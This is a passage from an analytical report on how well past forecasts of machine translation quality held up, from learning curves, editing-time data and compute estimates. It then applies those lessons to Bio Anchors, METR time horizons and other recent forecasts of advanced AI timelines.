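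Large language models also have learning curves. Saphra and colleagues reproduce a 2020 chart in which a model's error in predicting text falls steadily each time the training text grows by a given factor, much as Och's scores rose. But this error often fails to predict how people will judge a model's output. Forecasting translation quality from such a chart therefore requires knowing how prediction error relates to translation quality, and that relation may also change.

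The language of the text also matters. When Saphra and colleagues wrote in 2023, the training text of ChatGPT and similar systems was overwhelmingly English, so another trillion words might have contained very little in a language such as Bhojpuri. They also warn that the supply of natural text is limited. A curve can predict the gains from ten more doublings of the data even if there is only enough text for two.

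### Timing professional translators

Translated, a translation company based in Rome, tracked translation quality over time instead of against the amount of data. *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* presents the company's measure, time to edit, which is the time a professional spends checking and correcting a machine-translated passage, divided by the number of words in the original. A minute spent on a 20-word sentence is three seconds per word. The company had records of more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers who used Matecat, its editing program. Its analysis covered English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese.

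This measure has some advantages over BLEU. The texts came from paying customers, and the measure reflects how much work an error causes. A single wrong character may barely affect an automatic score but take a translator half a minute to think through.

According to The Next Web (2023), the average editing time fell from around 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds by January 2023. Translated describes the decline as "surprisingly linear". A straight line between the two figures falls by 0.2 seconds a year and reaches one second in early 2028. A top professional needs about one second per word to check a colleague's translation that requires no changes, and Translated called this point "singularity". The company expected to reach it "within the next several years", while MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* put it about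 six years away.

Translated had a commercial interest in this forecast. It sells professional translation and its own MT system, ModernMT, which nearly all its translators preferred by the end of the series. Its chief executive, Marco Trombetti, presented the results in speeches to the translation industry. In a press release, Translated (2022) predicted that reaching the goal would bring ten times as many requests for professional translation and at least 100 times the demand for MT. The company also chose the data, the exclusions and the threshold for reaching the goal, but not every choice made MT look better. It excluded jobs for large customers, where editing was much faster than average.

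The most awkward choice was to leave out every sentence that needed no correction, which may make the published series understate progress. Suppose, using invented figures, that a machine gets 20% of sentences right at first and 60% a few years later, and that translators spend one second per word on the correct sentences and three on the others. The average over all sentences falls from 2.6 to 1.8 seconds per word, but the company's measure stays at 3.

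The same exclusion makes the one-second goal hard to interpret. Every sentence in the series needed at least one correction, but one second is the time for sentences that need none. A machine could therefore be as good as a professional without the series ever reaching one second.

Editing times could also have fallen because the software improved or the translators became less careful. Translated thinks these effects were negligible because professionals took about as long as before to check perfect translations, and the number of errors in finished work had not changed significantly. These checks are sensible, but they also come from the company.

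The same machines look worse when judged by errors than by editing time. Translated found about 50 errors per 1,000 words in raw machine output, 10 after a top translator had corrected it and 5 after a second professional had reviewed it. By editing time, the machines were 60% of the way from their 2015 level to the goal, but their raw output still had five times as many errors as the text after one correction.

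### Other curves through the same points

Another language company, Logrus Global, objected to the straight line. *The path to signularity is not linear* argues that each halving of the error rate takes far more resources than the one before, so progress must slow down and machines may never reach the goal. As evidence, it cites the company's own tests, in which a far larger translation model scored only moderately better than a small one.

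The cost argument does not settle the matter, because the resources available for MT have also been multiplying. If each step costs twice as much as the last and developers' resources double every two years, they will take one step every two years and progress will be linear. Logrus Global has a better point when it says that many curves fit the same data. These three all pass through 3.5 seconds in mid-2015 and 2 seconds in January 2023:

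| Assumption | When editing takes one second per word |
|---|---|
| The time falls by 0.2 seconds every year | 2028 |
| The time falls by about 7% every year | 2032 |
| The excess over one second shrinks by the same percentage every year | Never exactly; 1.1 seconds in 2041 |

Halfway through the period, the three curves differ by less than 0.2 seconds per word. Averages over so many edits are precise enough to detect a difference of that size, and the company reports a straight line. But a gradual change in the mix of texts or translators could have made a curved trend look straight.

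The forecast for 2028 is still open. Extended to December 2026, the straight line gives about 1.2 seconds per word. The controlled tests suggest that the forecast may be too cautious, since the early date for milestone 4 (the level of a professional) is 2025, three years before the forecast. By the late dating, machines have not yet reached that milestone. The tests also measured the quality of translations rather than the time needed to correct them, so they cannot settle whether the forecast is too cautious.

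Translated's line continued through the change from statistical to neural MT, a change that had made the older learning curves useless as forecasts. The company had expected a sudden drop with each new kind of model but saw none, probably because translators switched at different times. A curve plotted against time can include the effect of new methods if they keep arriving at a similar pace, but seven or eight years is too short a period to show that they do.

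Translated explains the straight line by saying that every step towards human quality takes exponentially more resources, and that those resources (data, computing power and more efficient algorithms) have grown exponentially. The company cites growth of 6.2% a year in the number of words translated. At that rate the amount of data doubles every 11.5 years, so it would not have doubled between 2015 and 2023, and the 23 doublings implied by the 2008 curve would take about 265 years. Data can therefore have contributed only a little, and if the company's explanation is correct, nearly all of the improvement must have come from computing power and algorithms.

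## Predictions from computing power

Nobody seems to have estimated how much compute good machine translation would need and used that to predict when it would arrive. The closest anyone came was to estimate the speed of the human brain and when a cheap computer would match it.

### The speed of a brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known estimate of this kind. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job:

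1. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS.
4. Using such a machine in place of a person makes economic sense once it costs about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

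He checked the figure against chess. While playing, the computer Deep Blue had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This check is weak because he had no separate measurement of that share.

The date also depends on how fast computers improve. Moravec wrote that their capacity had doubled every 24 months after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. AI programs had about 500 MIPS in 1998, so they were 17.6 doublings short. The gap would close in 2033, 2024 or 2016, depending on which of the three rates continued. Grace (2015) reports that by 2009 Moravec expected closing the gap to take another 20 to 30 years, because costs were falling more slowly. A home computer then had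 about 10,000 MIPS, so he was assuming a doubling every 18 to 27 months. Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown.

Moravec wrote very little about language. He listed translation among the early disappointments of AI and offered a reason for the long wait that followed. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers moved to ever cheaper machines and stayed at about 1 MIPS. By 1998 they had hundreds of times more computing power, and machines could read text, recognise speech and "even translate languages". He also pictured human skills as a landscape that computing power slowly floods, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within about 50 years. He did not place translation in this landscape,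 so there is no date for it that can be checked.

### The translating telephone

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made two forecasts about translation for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and later graded them himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He predicted that people would commonly use translating telephones for many pairs of languages, with one person speaking English and a friend hearing Japanese, for example. He graded this forecast "essentially correct". He also predicted that hearing people would commonly use machines that translate speech in real time, and graded that forecast "correct".

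Kurzweil's main evidence was a few new telephone apps. One, Jibbigo, appeared in October 2009 for Spanish and English and covered five languages by 2010. He argued that "commonly used" does not mean ubiquitous. But in a 2011 HuffPost interview, *Ray Kurzweil on Translation Technology*, he said of spoken translation, "I wouldn't say it's quite common yet". The article gives the forecast's target year as 2019, not 2009. If he was right in 2011, the forecast for 2009 was at least two years too optimistic.

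Independent assessors rated the book's predictions much less accurate than Kurzweil did. He divided the book into 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 127 of them, or 86%, correct or essentially correct. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine volunteers made 531 assessments of 172 statements from the same book, taken in random order, on a five-point scale from true to false. They allowed him two extra years but gave no benefit of the doubt for vague wording. A second group of volunteers found 30% of the statements at least weakly true and 57% at least weakly false. The *Assessing Kurzweil* results put his accuracy at no more than 50%. Armstrong, in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, still thought a roughly even split between right and wrong was pretty good for ten-year predictions. The assessors published no separate score for translation, so their results are better evidence of how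 he grades himself than of how accurate his translation forecasts were.

The hardware forecasts are easier to check. The book predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. In late 2010 the fastest machine ran at about an eighth of that speed, and IBM planned to start up a machine with the predicted speed in 2012, so the forecast was only about three years early.

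A second hardware forecast was that a desktop device costing about $6,000 in 2019 dollars would reach the same speed by 2019. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a critical blog post, compares this with an Apple computer that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion operations a second. That is about 1,800 times slower than forecast, a gap of nearly 11 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, the forecast for cheap hardware was about 16 years too optimistic.

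In remarks collected on a page titled *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil says he used data on the price of computing in 1999 to predict human-level intelligence by 2029. In the HuffPost interview, he gave the same year for human-level translation and called the command of language "the epitome of human intelligence". His date for translation therefore seems to combine his forecast from computing prices with an assumption that translating well takes the whole of human intelligence. When the interviewer asked about methods, however, he talked about data rather than computing power. He had praised Franz Och's statistical approach in another of his books, and expected quality to keep rising as the databases grew.

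As a forecast of milestone 4, the level of a professional, 2029 is four years too late by the early dating and can't yet be judged by the late one. That is a good result for a forecast made in 2011, but two errors may have cancelled out. Cheap hardware arrived later than he expected, and translation needed less than the complete artificial mind he thought it would.

### The price of a better score

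By 2020 researchers had published enough neural systems to compare translation scores directly with training compute. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) compared performance with compute for several AI tasks. For English-to-French translation, they found 13 systems with enough detail about the hardware. They estimated each system's training compute by multiplying the number of processors by their speed and the training time. This tends to overstate the number of operations, because processors rarely run at full speed.

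They defined the error rate as 100 minus the BLEU score. On logarithmic scales, a straight line through the 13 systems explained 52% of the variation, and each tenfold increase in compute cut the error rate by about 5%. Ten times the compute would therefore lower an error rate of 54.4 to between 51 and 52. They summarised this as a dependence "of around 50", which means halving the error would take about 2^50, or a million billion, times as much compute.

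Thompson and colleagues then extended the line to two targets. A second type of curve, in which compute grows exponentially as the error falls, fitted the data almost equally well, so they gave both projections. Compute here is in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

| BLEU score | Compute, power law | Cost | Compute, exponential | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45.6 (best system at the time) | 10^21 | $10^4 | 10^21 | $10^4 |
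| 70 | 10^32 | $10^15 | 10^39 | $10^22 |
| 90 | 10^52 | $10^35 | 10^116 | $10^100 |

A quadrillion dollars is several times the world's annual output. The researchers did not expect anyone to spend that much, and concluded that deep learning would need far more efficient methods to reach such targets.

These were the wrong targets for judging when machines would translate well. Och's human translators scored only an estimated 63, and that score was raised by the use of several reference translations. In the Metaculus question about English–French translation, 50 was the professional level. The same straight line reaches 50 at only 35 to 70 times the compute of the best system of 2020, which would have cost less than $1 million. Depending on the target, then, the curve implies either that good translation is impossible or that a medium-sized company could afford it.

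The systems that later outscored professional reference translations were mostly large language models, whose developers rarely publish training compute. The European Union's AI Act singles out general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so 10^25 is a reasonable guess for a leading model of 2024. That is 10,000 times the compute of the 2020 record but one ten-millionth of the compute projected for a score of 70, so machines matched many professional translators with far less compute than the projection.

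Even the figure for 2020 depends on what one counts. Thompson and colleagues mention another translation system, the Evolved Transformer, which used more than 2 million hours of graphics-processor time. At 10 trillion operations a second, about the speed of a good graphics card then, that comes to 7 × 10^22 FLOP, 70 times the record system's total. The figure is so large because it includes an automatic search for a better network design. A forecaster who counts only the final training run would give an earlier date than one who includes all the experiments that led to it.

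### A formula for larger networks

The 13 English–French systems differed in many ways besides compute. Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues at Google made a cleaner comparison in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) by training networks that differed only in their number of layers. The networks learned to translate between English and German from 2.2 billion sentence pairs, enough that a shortage of text would not limit the results.

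They measured each network's loss, which is a penalty for being surprised by a human translation. If the network gives the next piece of the human translation a probability of *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*. A network that is certain of the right piece gets 0, and one that gives it a probability of one half gets 0.69. The loss is the average over a whole test set. Their formula for it is

loss = *α* × (*E*₀/*E*)^*p*ₑ × (*D*₀/*D*)^*p*𝒹 + *L*∞

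Here *E* and *D* are the numbers of adjustable parameters in the encoder and the decoder, and *E*₀ and *D*₀ are those of a baseline network with six layers in each. The researchers fitted the other constants separately for each test set. *L*∞ is the loss that remains however large the network becomes, and *α* is the baseline's reducible loss, the amount above *L*∞.

Suppose, with invented values, that *α* is 0.4 and the two exponents add up to 0.5. Quadrupling the parameters in both halves of the baseline network then halves its reducible loss to 0.2, and quadrupling them again halves it to 0.1. The gains get smaller but remain predictable. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) uses this approach of enlarging both halves together, which makes the loss a function of total size.

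Ghorbani and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to networks in which they had enlarged only the encoder or only the decoder, then using it to predict the loss of networks in which they had enlarged both. Some of these networks were larger than any in the fit. For English to German, the predictions accounted for 99.8% of the variation in loss, making them far more precise than any other forecast of translation from a curve.

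Readers care about the quality of translations, and a lower loss did not always improve the scores that measure it. When the test texts had been written in German and professionally translated into English, networks with a lower loss got higher BLEU scores for translating them back into German. When the texts had been written in English, larger networks still had a lower loss, but above a certain size their BLEU scores began to fall. Scores from BLEURT, which uses a neural network to rate translations, followed the same pattern. The second test is the realistic one, because people who need an English text in German usually have something that an English speaker wrote.

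Loss can fall without translation quality improving, partly because a network can become more confident in a word it would have chosen anyway. If a network translating "the green witch" raises the probability of *bruja* from 0.6 to 0.8, its penalty for that word falls from 0.51 to 0.22, but the translation stays the same. The loss also measures how well the network continues a human's translation, whereas in use it has to continue its own. The larger networks may still have translated better, because both scores compare the output with a human reference and may have missed improvements that people would have noticed.

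Extra compute can also fail to improve translation when the training text is poor. In another experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues trained networks on German web pages that a machine had translated into English. Above about 400 million parameters, larger networks did worse on the test sets. The network that had produced the English had 380 million parameters, and the researchers suspect that its size set the limit.

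The formula does not contain a year. To get a date from it, a forecaster would have to convert network size into compute, compute into money, and money into a year. The forecaster would also have to convert loss into quality that a reader would notice. On the early dating, machines had already reached milestone 3 (the level of an untrained bilingual) when the formula appeared.

### A back-cast from 1966, 1990 and 2005

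The computing requirement is now roughly known, so we can estimate what date a forecaster would have predicted had they known it all along. The back-cast below is this report's own calculation and uses rounded inputs. Nobody published anything like it at the time.

- Requirement: 10^21 FLOP, the figure that Thompson and colleagues give for the best system of 2020. Its BLEU score of 45.6 compares with 41.2 for Google's system of 2016, on which the early date for milestone 3 rests. The networks that Ghorbani and colleagues trained are consistent with this. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per piece of text, their baseline took about 4 × 10^20 FLOP and their largest network about ten times as much.
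- Time: ten million seconds, or nearly four months. The computer then needs to perform 10^14 operations a second, which is 100 million MIPS if one instruction counts as one operation. By coincidence, this is also Moravec's figure for the brain.
- Budget: about $3 million, ignoring inflation. By his prices this bought at most 1 MIPS in 1966 and about 3,000 MIPS in 1990, if many small computers could work together without loss. Interpolating between his figures for 1998 and 2009 gives about 10 million MIPS in 2005.

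The date is then

starting year + doubling time × log₂(speed needed ÷ speed affordable)

| Starting year | Affordable speed | Doublings needed | Date, doubling every 24 months | Date, doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 1 MIPS | 26.6 | 2019 | 2006 |
| 1990 | 3,000 MIPS | 15.0 | 2020 | 2013 |
| 2005 | 10 million MIPS | 3.3 | 2012 | 2010 |

A forecaster in 1966 would probably have assumed the post-war doubling time of 24 months, and the later two might have assumed 18 months. They would have predicted 2019, 2013 and 2010. Against the early date of 2016, the first prediction is three years late and the others are three and six years early. A forecaster with the right number would have done much better than the actual forecasters of the time, since ALPAC declined to name a date in 1966 and RAND's panel had recently expected a grammatical translator by about 1978.

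Oddly, the forecast made 50 years ahead does as well as the one made 26 years ahead, and better than the one made 11 years ahead. The budget explains part of this, since nobody in 2005 was planning to spend millions of dollars on training a neural translator, and by 2020 the record system cost only about $10,000 to train. The forecast also assumes that researchers use as much computing power as they can afford. According to Moravec, AI researchers failed to do this for 30 years.

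Small changes to the inputs move the dates a long way:

| Change | Extra doublings | Delay at 18 months | Delay at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the requirement | 3.3 | 5 years | 7 years |
| Requirement includes a search like the Evolved Transformer's | 6.2 | 9 years | 12 years |
| Budget of $10,000 | 8.2 | 12 years | 16 years |
| Requirement of 10^25 FLOP | 13.3 | 20 years | 27 years |

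A tenfold error in the estimate of required computing power shifts the forecast date by only five to seven years, because computers improve exponentially. This is the main attraction of the method, since the forecast can still fall in roughly the right decade. Errors in the doubling time matter more over long periods. For a forecast starting from 1966, the difference between doubling times of 18 and 24 months shifts the date by 13 years.

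The last row of the table uses the strict reading of milestone 3, which large language models met in 2024. With a requirement of 10^25 FLOP, the three forecasts become 2046, 2032 and 2030. All are too late, mostly because AI companies' budgets have grown far beyond $3 million. The same method, with the same prices, can therefore produce forecasts that are too early or too late, depending on which system sets the requirement.

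### A requirement known only afterwards

The back-cast gives its forecasters a number they could not have had in 1954, the 10^21 operations needed for machine translation. The developers of the Georgetown-IBM system thought at the time that the IBM 701 was more powerful than translation required. At 2,000 multiplications a second, it would have performed 2 × 10^10 operations in ten million seconds, or one fifty-billionth of 10^21. If the developers had based a forecast on computing power, they would have concluded that the hardware was already good enough. An error that large equals 36 doublings of computing power, which would take between 53 and 71 years.

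The compute needed for translation also depends on the method used. For image recognition, Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of better algorithms had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. If translation improved at the same rate, reaching the level of the 2020 system would have taken 10^22 FLOP with the methods of 2017 and 10^23 with those of 2014. Adjusting the back-cast for this moves its three dates to 2020, 2017 and 2016.

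These forecasts look excellent mostly because the calculation starts from a system that existed by 2020 and assumes a steeply higher computing requirement for each earlier year, so no plausible budget could have met it much earlier. To make the same forecasts in 1990, someone would have had to know that neural networks would become the leading method and how quickly researchers would improve them. Even Christopher Manning doubted the first of these in 2015.

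A forecaster could have estimated the computation required in advance by using the brain as a guide. Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecast of advanced AI, later developed this approach. If a person takes 20 years to become fluently bilingual, the brain performs about 6 × 10^22 operations in that time, at Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations a second. The back-cast for 2005 gives a date between 2019 and 2024 for this requirement, which closely fits the range for milestone 3.

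But Kurzweil's book, published a year after Moravec's article, put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations a second, 200 times Moravec's estimate. That figure gives a date between 2030 and 2039. Nobody could have known in 2005 which estimate would be more useful, and the success of the lower one doesn't show that it describes the brain correctly. Unlike a child, a translation network learns from far more text than any person could read, and it learns nothing about walking or faces.

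### Earliest dates and the order of arrival

Computing power is more useful for ruling dates out. At 1 MIPS, training the 2020 system would have taken about 30 million years. Machines bought for $3 million would have needed about 10,000 years in 1990 and about three years in 2005. Even with the complete design of a modern translation network, nobody could have trained it in ALPAC's time. The early 2000s were therefore about the earliest possible date for that method, and most of the uncertainty about budgets and doubling times moves this limit by only a decade or so.

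Such a limit applies only to the method the forecaster has in mind. METEO translated weather bulletins in 1977 with hand-written rules and very little compute, so a limit derived from neural networks would have wrongly ruled it out. For general text the limit held, but only because nobody found a method that worked with less compute. The limit also does not predict how long people will take to find the right method once the hardware is affordable. Neural MT needed affordable hardware, but it took the field about another decade to get there.

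Computing power may also help predict the order in which machines acquire skills. Moravec ranked chess as much easier for machines than hand-eye coordination, although most people find chess much harder. This order has held up better than the one implied by Frey and Osborne's probabilities for truck drivers and translators. But he also ranked social interaction among the hardest skills, alongside locomotion, and computers were holding fluent conversations while people still drove nearly all heavy trucks. Like Frey and Osborne's list, a ranking by brain power doesn't account for the supply of training examples, which is far larger for conversation and translation than for hand movements.

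## What the record implies for forecasts of advanced AI

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute transformative AI would need and when someone could afford that much. Transformative AI here means software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had made this kind of forecast for translation. People call hers Bio Anchors because its estimates of the compute needed start from biology.

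### How Bio Anchors reached a date

According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post from 2026, the calculation worked roughly like this:

1. Compute required. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra made several guesses about how much a transformative system would take. Some started from the computation in a human brain and varied the length of the tasks that the system would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another added up the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution, which comes to more than 10^40 FLOP. She weighted the guesses and combined them.
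2. Price. The same amount of compute gets cheaper every year.
3. Spending. Companies pay for larger and larger training runs.
4. Algorithmic progress. Researchers find better methods, so the same result takes less compute.
5. Date. Multiplying the growth from price, spending and algorithms gives the growth of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for how efficiently developers use it. The forecast date is the year in which effective compute reaches the requirement.

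*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the model's probabilities that the necessary compute would be affordable: about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra took 2050 as her median date for transformative AI, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

Hadshar also reports the model's results with inputs from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Their inputs lowered the chances to about 3%, 20% and 61% and moved the median date from 2050 to about 2080. Both versions used the same estimates of the compute required, including the biological guesses that attracted most of the ridicule, so the 30-year difference came from disagreement about growth rates.

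### A growth rate that was too low

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best methods could match AlexNet with about 44 times less compute, so the compute needed had halved roughly every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers cannot directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Astral Codex Ten puts her assumption at 30% a year, which would halve the compute needed every 32 months.

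The later check comes from John Crox. In 2025 he published a report card on Tom Davidson's revision of Bio Anchors, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, using measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI. These are the yearly growth factors that Astral Codex Ten takes from it, except for the 2.8, which follows from the two figures below it:

| | Assumed | Measured |
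|---|---|---|
| Compute used in training | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Astral Codex Ten describes the distance that the model had to cover as twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10^12. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* every year, that takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(*g*) years:

| Growth rates used | *g* | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both as assumed | 3.6 | 21.6 |
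| Measured compute, assumed algorithms | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| Assumed compute, measured algorithms | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| Both as measured | 10.7 | 11.7 |

Correcting the algorithmic rate alone removes more than eight of the ten years of error. A tenfold error in the compute required shifts the date by only one year at the measured rate and by less than two at the assumed rate. The first and last rows give 2041 and 2031, counting from 2020. The full model uses a range of requirements, so neither date is its output. The assumed rate is also uncertain. Crox gives about 2.5 for Davidson's original settings, and covering the distance at that rate would take 30 years.

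Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gives 2030. Faster growth alone moved the date to about 2034. The rest of the change came from lowering the compute requirement, on the grounds that systems in 2024 could already do a small share of AI research.

Epoch AI attributes the threefold yearly saving from "algorithmic progress" to better data as well as new training techniques. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the two by training small language models with the methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, the total is 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. That is well below Epoch AI's figure, but Patel and Han's largest training runs used a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and efficiency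 may have improved faster for the largest systems.

### How this error compares with the translation forecasts

Bio Anchors and the 2008 learning curve both underestimated how much methods would improve. The learning curve seemed to show that no realistic amount of text would close the gap to human translation, but extending it assumed that the method would stay the same. Cotra did better in Bio Anchors because she included a rate of improvement. Dostert and the RAND panels made the opposite mistake in the 1950s and 1960s, when they expected good translation long before anyone had a method that could produce it.

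A ten-year error in a forecast looking 21.6 years ahead is moderate by the standards of MT forecasts. RAND's forecast of a grammatical translator looked 14 years ahead and was about four decades too early for general text.

Astral Codex Ten calls the conclusion of Bio Anchors about twenty years too late, but transformative AI has not arrived, so this judgment compares an old forecast with newer ones. Only the forecast growth rates can be checked against outcomes so far. Effective compute grew faster than Cotra expected, but a forecast for 2050 could still be right if transformative AI requires much more compute than she thought.

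### Whether a new method makes the anchor irrelevant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to the whole approach. He distrusted the biological estimates and expected a change of method too fundamental to treat as a faster or slower rate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten compares this with aeroplanes. Nobody could build one in 1900 and many people could by 1920, so an estimate of the cost of flight based on the machines of 1900 would have been meaningless.

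Yudkowsky also argued that this made Cotra's date too late, because if known methods would not succeed until the 2050s, the many people looking for better ones would probably find one first. To illustrate with invented figures, if known methods have a 50% chance of succeeding by 2050 and an unknown method independently has the same chance, the chance that at least one succeeds by then is 75%.

Astral Codex Ten replies that the trends have mostly held so far. Since 2020, AI has improved largely through more compute, and researchers have been able to express the gains from better methods as a multiple of compute. The exception is a jump around 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering. According to the post, this jump was too small to be the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted.

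A forecaster who followed only pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, would have missed most of the progress between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

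Cotra's framework can still account for reasoning models afterwards, as a gain in efficiency. It can account for neural translation in the same way, but in 2014 nobody knew how large that gain would be. The MT back-cast likewise depended on a number that nobody knew in advance. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strong against precise dates but weaker against the general approach.

Another critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, thought that Bio Anchors mostly restated an assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper. He added in passing that its estimate of algorithmic progress rested on very little research, which proved the more important criticism. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that the model used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices. Using a range for each would have widened the spread of forecast dates.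 Without those ranges, the model put the chance of dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely at less than 10%.

### How people forecast advanced AI now

The most influential curve today comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. For example, a model that succeeds on half of the software tasks that take an expert four hours has a four-hour horizon, even if it finishes each one in ten minutes.

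METR first found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* gives an updated estimate of about three and a half months, or tenfold growth a year, for models released in 2024 and 2025. To turn this into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would seriously speed up its own development once the horizon was between a few weeks and a few months. Going from one working day (8 hours) to three months of work (500 hours) takes six doublings, which would take three and a half years at the old rate and 21 months at the new one.

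The choice of tasks matters to a forecast as much as the rate of improvement. In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

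Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, so if the ratio stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmarks by only about 18 months at the fast rate. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay could be much longer.

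The AI Futures Project combines trends of this kind with an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project member who expected it soonest, had earlier given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

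They changed their forecasts because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone sped up progress about 1.7 times (2^0.8). The forecasters had not expected so large a speed-up so soon. A simpler model by Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes* under February 2026, has eight parameters and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

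Surveys give later dates, but they are also older. Hadshar lists three from 2016 to 2019, with median dates of 2060, 2061 and 2068 for human-level machine intelligence. By 2023, AI researchers' median had moved to 2047. In 2022, the superforecasters gave 2060 for a system that could, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test against questioners trying to expose it.

| Forecast | Made in | Target | Median or most likely date |
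|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Advanced AI, defined by four tests | 2060 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| Davidson | 2023 | AGI | 2043 |
| Crox, with Davidson's model | 2025 | Automation of the whole economy | 2030 |
| Kwa | February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

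Every forecast of a date after 2040 was made in 2023 or earlier. Newer forecasts could give earlier dates because forecasters learned from fast progress, or because they are overreacting to it. Some also predict easier milestones, since AI could automate AI research years before it automates the whole economy.

These forecasts are also less independent than they look in a table. Davidson built on Cotra's model, Crox built on Davidson's, and Kwa built on the AI Futures Project's. The latest AI Futures forecast depends on METR's estimate for a single company. An error in a shared input would affect several forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts.

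### The break in trend in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models after pretraining, which measures how well they predict text. Lower log-perplexity means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that log-perplexity is the key to following AI progress and proposes it as a common measure for safety standards. It is the same kind of loss that Ghorbani and colleagues used for translation networks.

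Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the loss figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, where Cotra now works. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

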